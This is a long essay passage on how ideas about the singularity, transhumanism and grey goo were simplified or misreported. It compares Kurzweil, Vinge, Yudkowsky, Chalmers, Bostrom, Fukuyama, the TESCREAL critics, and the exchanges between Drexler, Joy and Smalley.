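Kurzweil's central claim is that technological change is accelerating, with the power of information technology growing exponentially. He dated the singularity by choosing a threshold on that curve. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the book's argument, he expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, a change he considered profound enough to count as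 a singularity. He ruled out the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded enough.

The date therefore depends on the threshold. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower brings the singularity forward by about ten years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Kurzweil has described the threshold in different ways. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he spoke of a billionfold increase in the intelligence of "the human/machine civilization" by 2045. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a millionfold increase in "our intelligence", also by 2045. One figure may be for civilisation and the other for individuals, but a reader who remembers only the date won't know what is supposed to happen then.

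### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) separated the theories into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
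| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after that point is completely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can find ways to become smarter still, which creates positive feedback | The feedback runs away and rapidly produces superintelligence |

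"Runs away" here means that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, an idea Yudkowsky took from nuclear chain reactions. If the average is 1.1, one improvement leads to about 117 in the fiftieth round (1.1⁵⁰). If it is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of only ten, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), and the process dies out. Both cases involve feedback, so the core claim can be true even if the strong claim is false.

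Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. In his example, someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it predicts what smarter minds will achieve. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would speed up once it depended on minds running at the speed of transistors. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, since "superintelligence will follow rapidly" is itself a prediction about what smarter minds will do, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out.

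Kurzweil's 2045 date has the same problem as the forecast for 2099. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, so the 2045 date requires the curve to remain reliable for another 15 years, during which machines would overtake people. Predicting when smarter-than-human intelligence will first arrive does not create this problem, and Vinge made such a prediction himself.

Yudkowsky formulated the strong claims, and not all the people he lists hold them in full. Vinge made guesses about life after the singularity, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that seeing beyond it was difficult but not impossible.

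Yudkowsky himself once mixed two of the theories. In a 1996 essay, he assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by those doing it. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total approaches four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), when speed would in theory become infinite. He predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

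### How the meanings merged

By 2007 Yudkowsky was already complaining about "Singularity paste", his name for a mixture of the three schools. Kurzweil's fame helped to spread it. A Fortune article on him gives 2045 "or so" as the date when technology will advance too fast for "strictly biological" humans to comprehend, which attaches Kurzweil's date to something close to Vinge's limit. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes Kurzweil himself as saying, right after giving the date, that "we can't even imagine what will happen". So journalists did not do all the mixing. A website of Kurzweil's writings even carries Vinge's 1993 essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*

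The organisations' names made the theories harder to tell apart. In a statement of its views, the Singularity Institute said it didn't know when an intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem requiring new insight, so Moore's law would not solve it. This is far from Kurzweil's position, but the institute's name shared the word "singularity" with his books and with Singularity University, which he co-founded. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute sold the Singularity Summits to Singularity University after they had run annually from 2006 to 2012.

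The sale led the institute to change its name. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to this to avoid "brand confusion" with the university. In its market research, researchers also said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name suited a move towards technical research, and MIRI's new website described the old focus as "movement-building". The announcement doesn't mention that "singularity" has several meanings, although confusion with a university co-founded by Kurzweil is a closely related problem.

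Some of the institute's own audience also missed the distinction. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the new name, one reader asked for another "snappy term" for very big changes caused by exponential improvement in many technologies. That describes accelerating change, the theory the institute had tried to keep separate from its own.

### The rapture of the nerds

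Critics sometimes call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. The joke has friendly versions too, such as the title of *Digital Rapture*, an anthology that includes Vinge's essay.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more precisely. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science writing on robotics and AI.

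The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's 2005 book well. He calls our bodies frail, says we will be able to live as long as we want, and expects intelligence to spread through the universe. Vinge also uses religious language. He imagines a universe of "benevolent gods" and ends his essay with physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension.

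The comparison is most useful for explaining why people believe in the singularity. If the theory offers an escape from death, people may accept it on weak evidence, so we can infer little about its truth from its popularity. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes the belief that people will upload their minds into machines as "ubiquitous" in public discussions of the subject. Forecasters may also have a motive to choose dates they could live to see. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would turn 97 in 2045, the year he forecasts for the singularity. This does not prove that he chose the date for that reason, but it is a good reason to check how he arrived at it.

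We can't judge whether an argument is wrong by its resemblance to a religion. Good made a causal claim, that a machine better than people at designing machines would produce still better ones. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on facts such as how much harder each improvement is than the last, and people's hopes don't change those facts. A warning about an approaching asteroid would also sound apocalyptic, but we would test it by checking the asteroid's orbit.

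The comparison also fits some users of the word much better than others. The Singularity Institute wrote that it did not see its job as predicting whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts with the technological paradise that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined, then turns to "AI doomers", a label usually applied by others to people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Thelot describes their scenario as beginning with "the arrival of the Singularity", but it ends with everyone dead. It therefore lacks two of Geraci's three elements, a heavenly world and purified bodies.

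In popular use, even Geraci's careful comparison can become an insult. Yudkowsky described a fourth meaning of "singularity", which people invent after reading "a blog post about a newspaper article". In this meaning, the singularity is "geek religion", a belief among some crazy nerds that something huge will happen. This version leaves out all three theories and their reasoning, so critics have nothing to test.

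### A version open to argument

Chalmers's paper shows how to state the idea so that people can argue with it. He chose Good's theory as the core meaning of "singularity" and defined three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

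1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence is coming. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chalmers deliberately kept this category narrow, because the conclusion would be almost trivially true if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

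He gave his own estimates separately, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half but saying he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before 2040. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because software was the main bottleneck. If human-level AI arrives before 2040, his timing will have been too cautious, but that won't refute the three premises.

Critics can say which part of Chalmers's argument they reject. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought, which threatens the first premise. Chalmers replied that the AI need not be a computer in the usual sense. John Searle objected that a perfect emulation of a brain might still lack a mind, and Chalmers answered by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He also stated his assumption that intelligence can be compared between systems, which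 others may want to challenge.

Readers can also assign probabilities to the premises. Someone who gives the first premise a 90% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true should give the conclusion at least 36% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Another reader who arrives at 5% can look for the premise they disagree about. The format drew detailed criticism, and Chalmers later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions on the paper.

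This did not stop everyone from grouping Chalmers with Kurzweil. After hearing Chalmers give a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on the website of IEET, a think tank, that the argument extrapolates from the rapid growth of computing power to an explosion. The talk may have relied more on hardware than the paper did. The paper does discuss a "speed explosion" driven by ever-faster processors, but Chalmers treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, and none of his three premises mentions computing power.

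## How critics' accounts of transhumanism differ from what transhumanists wrote

Pigliucci attributed to Chalmers an argument that was closer to Kurzweil's. Critics of transhumanism have often similarly attributed to the whole movement a claim made by some of its members or by a neighbouring group. Transhumanists have sometimes done the same to their critics. To judge such a charge, we need to compare it with what the accused had published, and when.

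### What the founding texts contain

Three documents come closest to a transhumanist creed. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) sets out the outlook of the movement's Extropian wing. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) answers common questions for the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), drawing on comments from dozens of members. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) is an eight-point statement first drafted in 1998. The board of Humanity+, as the WTA later called itself, adopted the current wording in 2009.

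| | More's principles | The FAQ | The Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies | At least a 20% chance of an existential disaster before people can become posthuman | Reducing existential risk is an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding |
| Choice | Coercion is unacceptable, even for someone's own good | People may choose to stay unenhanced, and others should respect that | Wide personal choice over enhancement |
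| Equality | Laws bind legislators and enforcers like everyone else | Progressive taxes and publicly funded enhancement can reduce inequality | Concern for the interests and dignity of all people |
| Perfection | Endless improvement, no "static utopia" | Too little is known to describe a posthuman society | "Not all change is progress" |

("Posthuman" here means a possible future being whose basic capacities go so far beyond ours that we would no longer clearly call it human.)

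The texts also contain bolder passages. Two sentences after recommending caution, More wrote that Extropians "favor surging ahead". Quoting only one of these remarks is selective, whether a critic or a defender does it. In the FAQ, Bostrom argued that because about 150,000 people die every day, delaying life extension by a week "equals one million avoidable premature deaths". That figure (150,000 × 7 = 1.05 million) includes deaths from every cause, so the claim holds only if the technology would have prevented them all.

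Max More also revised his principles, so the date of a quotation matters. In the 1995 version, he praised the free market and wrote that society was evolving away from democracy and other systems towards power shared among autonomous agents. By 1998 he had replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society" and wrote that Extropians were not attached to any particular economic structure. "Libertarian" therefore describes the 1995 version much better than the later one, although the 1998 reading list still included Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek.

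A misreading led the author to improve the name of another principle, from "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress". *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, a mailing-list post defending the change, explains that the old name had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, "a 'pave over the universe' image".

Critics also had some reason to think that early Extropians took risk lightly. In *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag*, a regular speaker at the Extropians' conferences called a critic's research shallow, but admitted that "until recently" they had stressed the possible benefits of new technologies more than the dangers.

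### Fukuyama's dangerous idea

In 2004 the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight writers which idea would pose the greatest threat to humanity's welfare if people embraced it. Francis Fukuyama, a political economist who sat on the US President's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism. In his history of the movement, Bostrom put the phrase "the world's most dangerous idea" in quotation marks and credited it to Fukuyama. The phrase is a fair summary of Fukuyama's answer to the magazine's question, but it doesn't appear in the text of *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama, 2004). It comes from the heading of the series, which has the plural "ideas".

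Fukuyama's main argument is about equality. He thinks equal rights rest on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. He says transhumanists want to modify that essence, and asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind.

Bostrom (2004) replied in an essay also called *Transhumanism*. He argued that Fukuyama needed three assumptions:

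1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only those who have it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. The enhancements that transhumanists want would remove it.

Bostrom doubted the first assumption, that there is a human essence, but his stronger point was that no single meaning of "essence" makes the other two true. If the essence is peculiar to our species, then the second assumption, that only beings with the essence deserve rights, is false, because a visitor from space with consciousness and moral agency would deserve rights without it. If the essence is something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency, then the third assumption, that enhancement would destroy the essence, is false, because a better memory or a longer life would not take that capacity away.

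This answers the claim that enhancement would destroy the moral basis for equal rights. It does less to answer Fukuyama's political worry that enhanced people might claim more rights whether or not they deserved them. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) came closer. Bostrom pointed out that Western societies have extended full moral status to more and more groups, and that laws already protect weak people from strong ones. His example was that the tallest 90% of the population could join forces to kill the shortest tenth, but don't. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since being tall gives people much less power over others than being far more intelligent would. Bostrom treated a single being or small group able to take over the planet as a separate case, and wrote that its creator would have to make sure it was humane.

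Fukuyama raised the problem of inequality between rich and poor, which transhumanists had already admitted. Bostrom had written in the FAQ a year earlier that only the wealthiest might be able to afford intelligence enhancement at first. Fukuyama's essay mentions neither this admission nor the proposed remedies, so a reader could easily think that transhumanists had overlooked the problem.

Fukuyama also asked whether everyone else would have to follow once some people had moved ahead. This is a better objection, because respecting someone's decision to stay unenhanced won't help them compete for a job against people who are enhanced. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggested favouring enhancements that are good in themselves, such as health, over those that only help people beat their rivals, such as height. But intelligence is good in itself and also helps people beat their rivals, and it is one of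 the things transhumanists most want to enhance.

Two of Fukuyama's charges misstate what transhumanists had written. He wrote that they are "happy to leave behind" the mortal beings around them, but Bostrom had written that people "are not disposable" and that the aim was to give existing people the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them. Fukuyama also implied that transhumanists do not grasp how closely our good traits depend on our bad ones. For example, he argued that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Max More had not discussed that example, but he had described Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach" because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He and Fukuyama both saw this danger but disagreed about whether to experiment anyway.

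Fukuyama's description of transhumanists as wanting humanity to move to "the next stage as a species" is fairer to More than to Bostrom. More wrote of accelerating "our move" to a posthuman condition, whereas Bostrom emphasized individual choice.

Bostrom misread Fukuyama in turn. Fukuyama had joked that transhumanists were "just about the last group I'd like to see live forever", and Bostrom took this as a wish for their deaths. In 2005 he also grouped Fukuyama with the bioethicist Leon Kass, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and others as "bioconservatives", whom he described as arguing for global bans on many kinds of enhancement. In his 2004 essay, Fukuyama calls for humility and does not mention a ban. Bostrom did warn, however, that any brief description would skip over significant differences within each camp.

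### Equal value and "human racism"

*The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006), published by the bioethics group CBC Network, made a harsher version of the equality charge. It reported that James Hughes, a sociologist who was then a leading figure in the WTA, had told a conference that society must cast off "human racism", his term for the belief that people have equal moral status merely because they are human. It concluded from this that the movement "fervently rejects the intrinsic and equal value of all human life".

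The article was right to treat the remark as more than one man's opinion. Bostrom had used almost the same term in the FAQ, where he wrote that transhumanists reject the "human racist" view that moral status depends strongly on species. But someone can reject that view and still think all people have equal value, for example because all are conscious. The Declaration calls for solidarity with all people and concern for their dignity.

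The critics' worry still has some basis in the text. Bostrom wrote that factors such as sentience and the capacity for autonomous moral choice may together determine the *degree* of someone's moral status. If so, a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia might have a lower moral status than a healthy adult. He left the question open in the FAQ, and in 2005 he suggested deciding the status of fetuses and late-stage Alzheimer's patients separately. A fair critic could say that transhumanists had not secured equal status for every human being. That is a serious charge, but it differs from saying that they fervently reject equal status.

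### The charge of seeking perfection

The philosopher Don Ihde accused technology enthusiasts of worshipping several "idols", including paradise. Max More replied in *H+: True Transhumanism*, a 2009 essay published by Metanexus. He complained that Ihde attacked views that few or no transhumanists held and cited no works by the only three people he named: Moravec, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and Kurzweil, who doesn't accept the transhumanist label.

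More's own texts support his denial that transhumanism involves a belief in perfection. In 1998 he rejected plans for a perfect society, and he coined the word "extropia" for an open society that keeps improving without reaching a final state, though that goal may be unrealistic.

Max More went too far when he wrote that the idea of paradise belongs to religious thinking and not to transhumanism. David Pearce, who founded the WTA with Bostrom, advocates "paradise-engineering", a programme to abolish suffering in humans and animals through biotechnology. Bostrom listed it in the FAQ as one of the movement's main currents. Pearce's paradise isn't static, because he expects people to experience varying degrees of bliss, but it is hard to describe as merely gradual improvement. By calling his own version "true transhumanism", More made the movement look more uniform than it was.

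He also directed part of the charge at singularitarians. Some of them, he wrote, might be prone to "a kind of magical thinking", since they expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world almost instantly, though he added that they were acutely aware of the dangers. He cited transhumanists' many writings on risk as evidence against Ihde. But he was the movement's most prominent Extropian, and he said that he personally thought the emphasis on risk had gone too far.

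Bostrom complained in the FAQ that reporters often wrote that transhumanists "claim to be transhuman", meaning that they consider themselves more advanced than other people. That does not follow from believing that everyone should have the chance to go beyond present human limits. The early futurist FM-2030 did list supposed signs of being transhuman, including plastic surgery and frequent travel, but Bostrom rejected the list.

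### What the member surveys show

The founding texts show what a few authors wrote and others endorsed. For what members believed, the best evidence comes from surveys. The WTA surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and got more than 1,100 responses, which Hughes (2007) analysed in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*. Agreement was high on the most basic points:

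| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People have a right to use technology to extend their abilities | 95% |
| Becoming many times more intelligent would be good | 92% |
| The well-being of all sentient beings matters | 81% |
| Living for hundreds of years or longer would be good | 80% |
| I would consider uploading my mind to a computer if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person | 78% |
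| Parents should be able to have children by cloning once it is safe | 76% |

Members were less united than these figures suggest. The surveys were partly meant to find ten statements that could identify a transhumanist, and all six statements cited here are among the ten with the most agreement. Even so, a fifth of respondents did not say that living for centuries, one of the movement's best-known aims, would be good.

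Members were more divided on religion, with about 62% describing themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular and 24% as religious or spiritual. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that 77% of its 120 members were theists. Their economic views were also mixed, with 35% conservative, 33% moderate and 21% progressive. Only 7% were conservative on cultural issues, which fits Bostrom's remark in his history that few people combine transhumanism with cultural conservatism.

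These figures are imprecise because all the respondents chose to take part, and people with strong opinions are more likely to do so. The WTA had about 3,000 members in 2005. If 1,100 different members answered and 24% of them were religious or spiritual, that is 264 people. The true share of the membership could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the others were) to 72% (if all of them were). Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. The IEET report on a 2012 online poll, which collected 818 responses in nine days, handled this well by stating that it would describe "who the transhumanists are (that participated in the survey)", though a retelling could easily omit the qualification in brackets.

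Critics can also flatten survey results. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third of respondents to the WTA's third survey expected technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He inferred that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies they thought would do great harm. But people can expect a cataclysm without welcoming it, and some respondents may have joined the WTA to help prevent one. "Cataclysmic" can also describe a violent upheaval whose results are not all bad. The title applies "nihilists" to the whole movement, including the two-thirds who did not make the prediction.

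The surveys offer limited evidence about transhumanists' politics. Hughes advocates "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to everyone. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, accused him of crediting transhumanism with support for a basic income when only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists favoured it. The post gave no figures, but it was right that a leader can misattribute views to a movement to make it look better. Hughes's own account in the journal Zygon is more careful, and distinguishes libertarian Extropians, the liberal democratic World Transhumanist Association, singularitarians, religious transhumanists and radical democrats.

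### A candidate for the whole movement

A movement's own spokesman can flatten its position. Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for US president in 2016. When he announced his campaign, he gave three aims: to overcome death and ageing within 15 to 20 years, to create a culture that embraces radical technology, and to set up safeguards against dangerous technology. The third aim resembles the Declaration's concern with risk, but he toured the country in a bus made to look like a giant coffin, which publicized only the fight against death.

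Other transhumanists objected to Istvan speaking for them. Amon Twyman, who founded the party's British counterpart, published a statement headed "Zoltan Istvan does not speak for the Transhumanist Party". Journalists could quote Istvan accurately and still misreport the movement, because many readers would assume that the Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate spoke for transhumanists. The deadline for ending ageing was Istvan's own, and neither the FAQ nor the Declaration sets one.

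### The TESCREAL bundle

The most ambitious grouping of these movements came from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they joined seven of them under one acronym:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that humans will merge with technology and spread through space
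- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

Gebru and Torres argued that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from transhumanism and related movements, which they traced to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They concluded that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety, instead of pursuing AGI.

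The critics have strong evidence that these movements had people in common, and the founding texts support it. More, Pearce and Bostrom all helped write the Declaration, and More thanked Bostrom for comments on the Extropian principles. In the FAQ, Bostrom listed Extropianism and singularitarianism as currents within transhumanism, so the critics did not invent the link between the three. He also recommended acting to "minimize net existential risk", an idea that later became central to longtermism.

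Shared funding is weaker evidence. The investor Peter Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute and was an early backer of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded research on existential risk and invested in Anthropic. These links help explain how ideas reached AI companies, but they don't show that everyone who took the money agreed with the donor or with the other recipients.

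The argument about eugenics depends heavily on what the word means. Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom noted in the FAQ that Huxley's meaning was "not quite the contemporary one", and condemned the forced sterilisation and the racial and class prejudice of the old programmes. Gebru and Torres replied to this sort of defence by describing a second wave of eugenics, which relies on new technology and parents' choices instead of state coercion but still aims to improve the human stock. They also cited a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023.

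In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that parents arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective genetic methods, though the law should rarely force them to. He also accepted that some disability activists would call subsidies for such methods eugenic. A critic who explains the broad meaning of "eugenics" and objects to these passages is engaging with what transhumanists wrote. But if readers come away thinking that transhumanists support forced sterilisation, the critic has misled them. The email is good evidence about Bostrom's attitudes at the time, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of people who later joined the movements in the acronym.

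In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier public versions of the argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because they thought it treated personal connections as evidence of a common purpose. They also objected that it left out the left-wing tradition in futurist thought. Hughes belongs to that tradition, so he has the knowledge to make this objection and an interest in making it. Ozy Brennan also argued, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) in the magazine Asterisk, that the label hides important disagreements among the people it covers.

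In one of his surveys, *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), Hughes reported that almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, while a quarter supported only transhumanism. The two views clearly go together, but about a third of the transhumanists in the sample (25 ÷ 70, or 36%) did not support singularitarianism, the S in the acronym, so a critic would have been wrong to assume that every transhumanist was a singularitarian.

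Disagreement about AI is an even bigger problem for the bundle. MIRI wants an international halt, while others who share much of its history are building AGI as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres can reasonably answer that both sides treat superintelligence as the most important event in history, and that MIRI's early work helped make it a respectable goal. Their evidence of shared people and money supports that claim about influence.

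We cannot use the same evidence to determine what a particular person believes. We can predict that someone who endorses the Declaration favours wide personal choice about enhancement, because the document commits them to it. But a critic who wants to show whether a member of one of the seven movements wants AGI built quickly, slowly or not at all has to quote that person, because membership alone does not settle it.

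## How a vivid example replaces the argument it illustrated

An illustration can stand in for a position, just as a group label can. Grey goo, the paperclip maximiser and Roko's basilisk each began as part of a longer argument, and many people now know the illustration without the argument. Journalists and critics were partly responsible, but so were the people who came up with the examples or tried to suppress them.

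### Grey goo

Nanotechnology now means almost any work with matter at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where it had a narrower meaning. He proposed "assemblers", robots about the size of bacteria that would build products by joining individual molecules. An assembler could build copies of itself. In one of the book's examples, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators, as long as the raw materials lasted.

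Drexler then considered what such growth could do outside a laboratory. Drexler imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones with inedible leaves, and tough artificial bacteria that "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduced. He thought such replicators could easily be unstoppable, "at least if we make no preparation". People in the field called this the "gray goo problem", though the replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name made the point that outcompeting all life on Earth need not make a replicator valuable, and that it could still be less interesting than crabgrass.

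Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had included a worst case because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. He expected the scenario to cause some discomfort, but did not foresee that swarms of "nanobugs" would dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology.

His fear about readers was reasonable. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the book in the 1980s and came away calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He had not forgotten the subject entirely, since he told a nanotechnology conference in 1989 that scientists must worry about ethics.

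Joy's essay appeared in Wired in April 2000 and did more than any other article to make grey goo famous. He included the condition about preparation when he quoted Drexler, and said he found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive. He also wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) explains that Drexler thought self-replication was a manageable problem, while Joy thought it was uncontrollable and wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. The disagreement was honest, but people who first read about grey goo in Joy's essay saw it presented as a reason to stop, which was not how Drexler had used it.

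Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They give Joy part of the credit for the increase, but the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the same year as his essay, and much of the coverage was about laboratory breakthroughs.

Novelists had been using the idea for years by then. Bennett and Sarewitz found at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology from 1985 to 2000. In one of them, Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, self-replicating "nanites" escape from a scientist's body and take over the rest of humanity. The novel came out a year before Drexler's book, so not every swarm in fiction can have come from him.

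The best-known novel was Michael Crichton's bestseller *Prey* (2002). University of Toronto Magazine describes its villains as swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people and make them melt. The magazine also says that Drexler's replicators would eat every living thing and leave grey goo "in their wake". In Drexler's scenario, the replicators are the goo. This small error loses the point of the name, which is that the goo itself could outcompete life.

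### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, believed that assemblers were impossible. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered in an open letter. Chemical & Engineering News printed it with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

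Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would put whole reactive molecules into position, and the atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He compared this to how enzymes and ribosomes work in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so machines that relied on them could never make steel or silicon.

In the third letter, Drexler proposed desktop factories quite unlike cells, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley still objected that if a robot arm pushed two molecules together, they would usually react in the wrong way, and that positioning alone could reliably make only a very short list of products.

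Smalley's original argument about fingers therefore addressed a design Drexler had not proposed, but his final argument was a serious objection to the actual design. Drexler answered that his 1992 book *Nanosystems* had dealt with such problems and had survived a decade of scrutiny. Their exchange of four letters was too brief to settle the dispute.

Smalley closed his reply by writing about fear. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the top 30. Almost half treated self-replicating nanobots as a real possibility, and most of the writers feared a future in which such machines spread. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler, and he promised that the self-replicating nanobot "of your dreams" would never exist. Drexler had ruled out roaming nanobots in the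 letter Smalley was answering.

The essays are also weak evidence about who frightened the students. Nearly half of 30 is at most 14 essays, all from a group selected as the best. *Prey* had come out only the year before, so the students may well have got the idea from Crichton.

### A factory that cannot run away

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, whose main claim was that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. The Institute of Physics explained the reasoning in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A runaway replicator would have to contain a complete manufacturing system and all the instructions for copying itself. It would also have to turn living matter into raw materials, move around, and have no built-in limits.

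A factory made of simple robot arms would not meet these requirements. An arm taken out of the factory would be inert. The whole factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified materials.

"Exponential" is easy to misunderstand here. Phoenix and Drexler's point was that manufacturing can grow exponentially without any machine that copies itself unaided. Drexler had written in 2003 that such factories could build more factories. If each one builds another in every round of production, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten rounds (2¹⁰). But people would have to supply the materials, and growth would end when they stopped.

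Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler accepted that physical law permits runaway replicators, but argued that building one would be difficult and that somebody would have to do it deliberately. Phoenix was far more concerned that people might use molecular manufacturing to make powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities, which could lead to an arms race or war.

The press release includes all of this, but its opening is much less careful. The title describes Drexler as slaying myths, and the first sentence says the paper "admits" that self-replicating machines are not vital and that manufacturing can be "inherently safe". "Admits" makes a research result sound like a confession. The word is partly fair, since Drexler had relied on tiny replicators in 1986, but he says researchers had begun discarding them more than a decade before the paper.

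The distortion grew between the press release and the news, as it often does. According to Drexler, the Sydney Morning Herald reported him as now saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that nanotechnology weapons were a far more serious danger. Phoenix and Drexler had argued that factories would be safe from one kind of accident. Without that limit, the claim contradicted their warning about weapons.

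When asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have described the risks, but under a less catchy name than "grey goo". He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. It surely would have, but in 1986 he wanted people to notice the dangers, and Joy forgot most of that section even with the catchy name. Drexler would also have described desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

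Specialists have also tried a new name. The technical book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls "global ecophagy" (eating the environment) the more accurate term but acknowledges that people usually say "gray goo".

### Did grey goo cause denial and polarisation?

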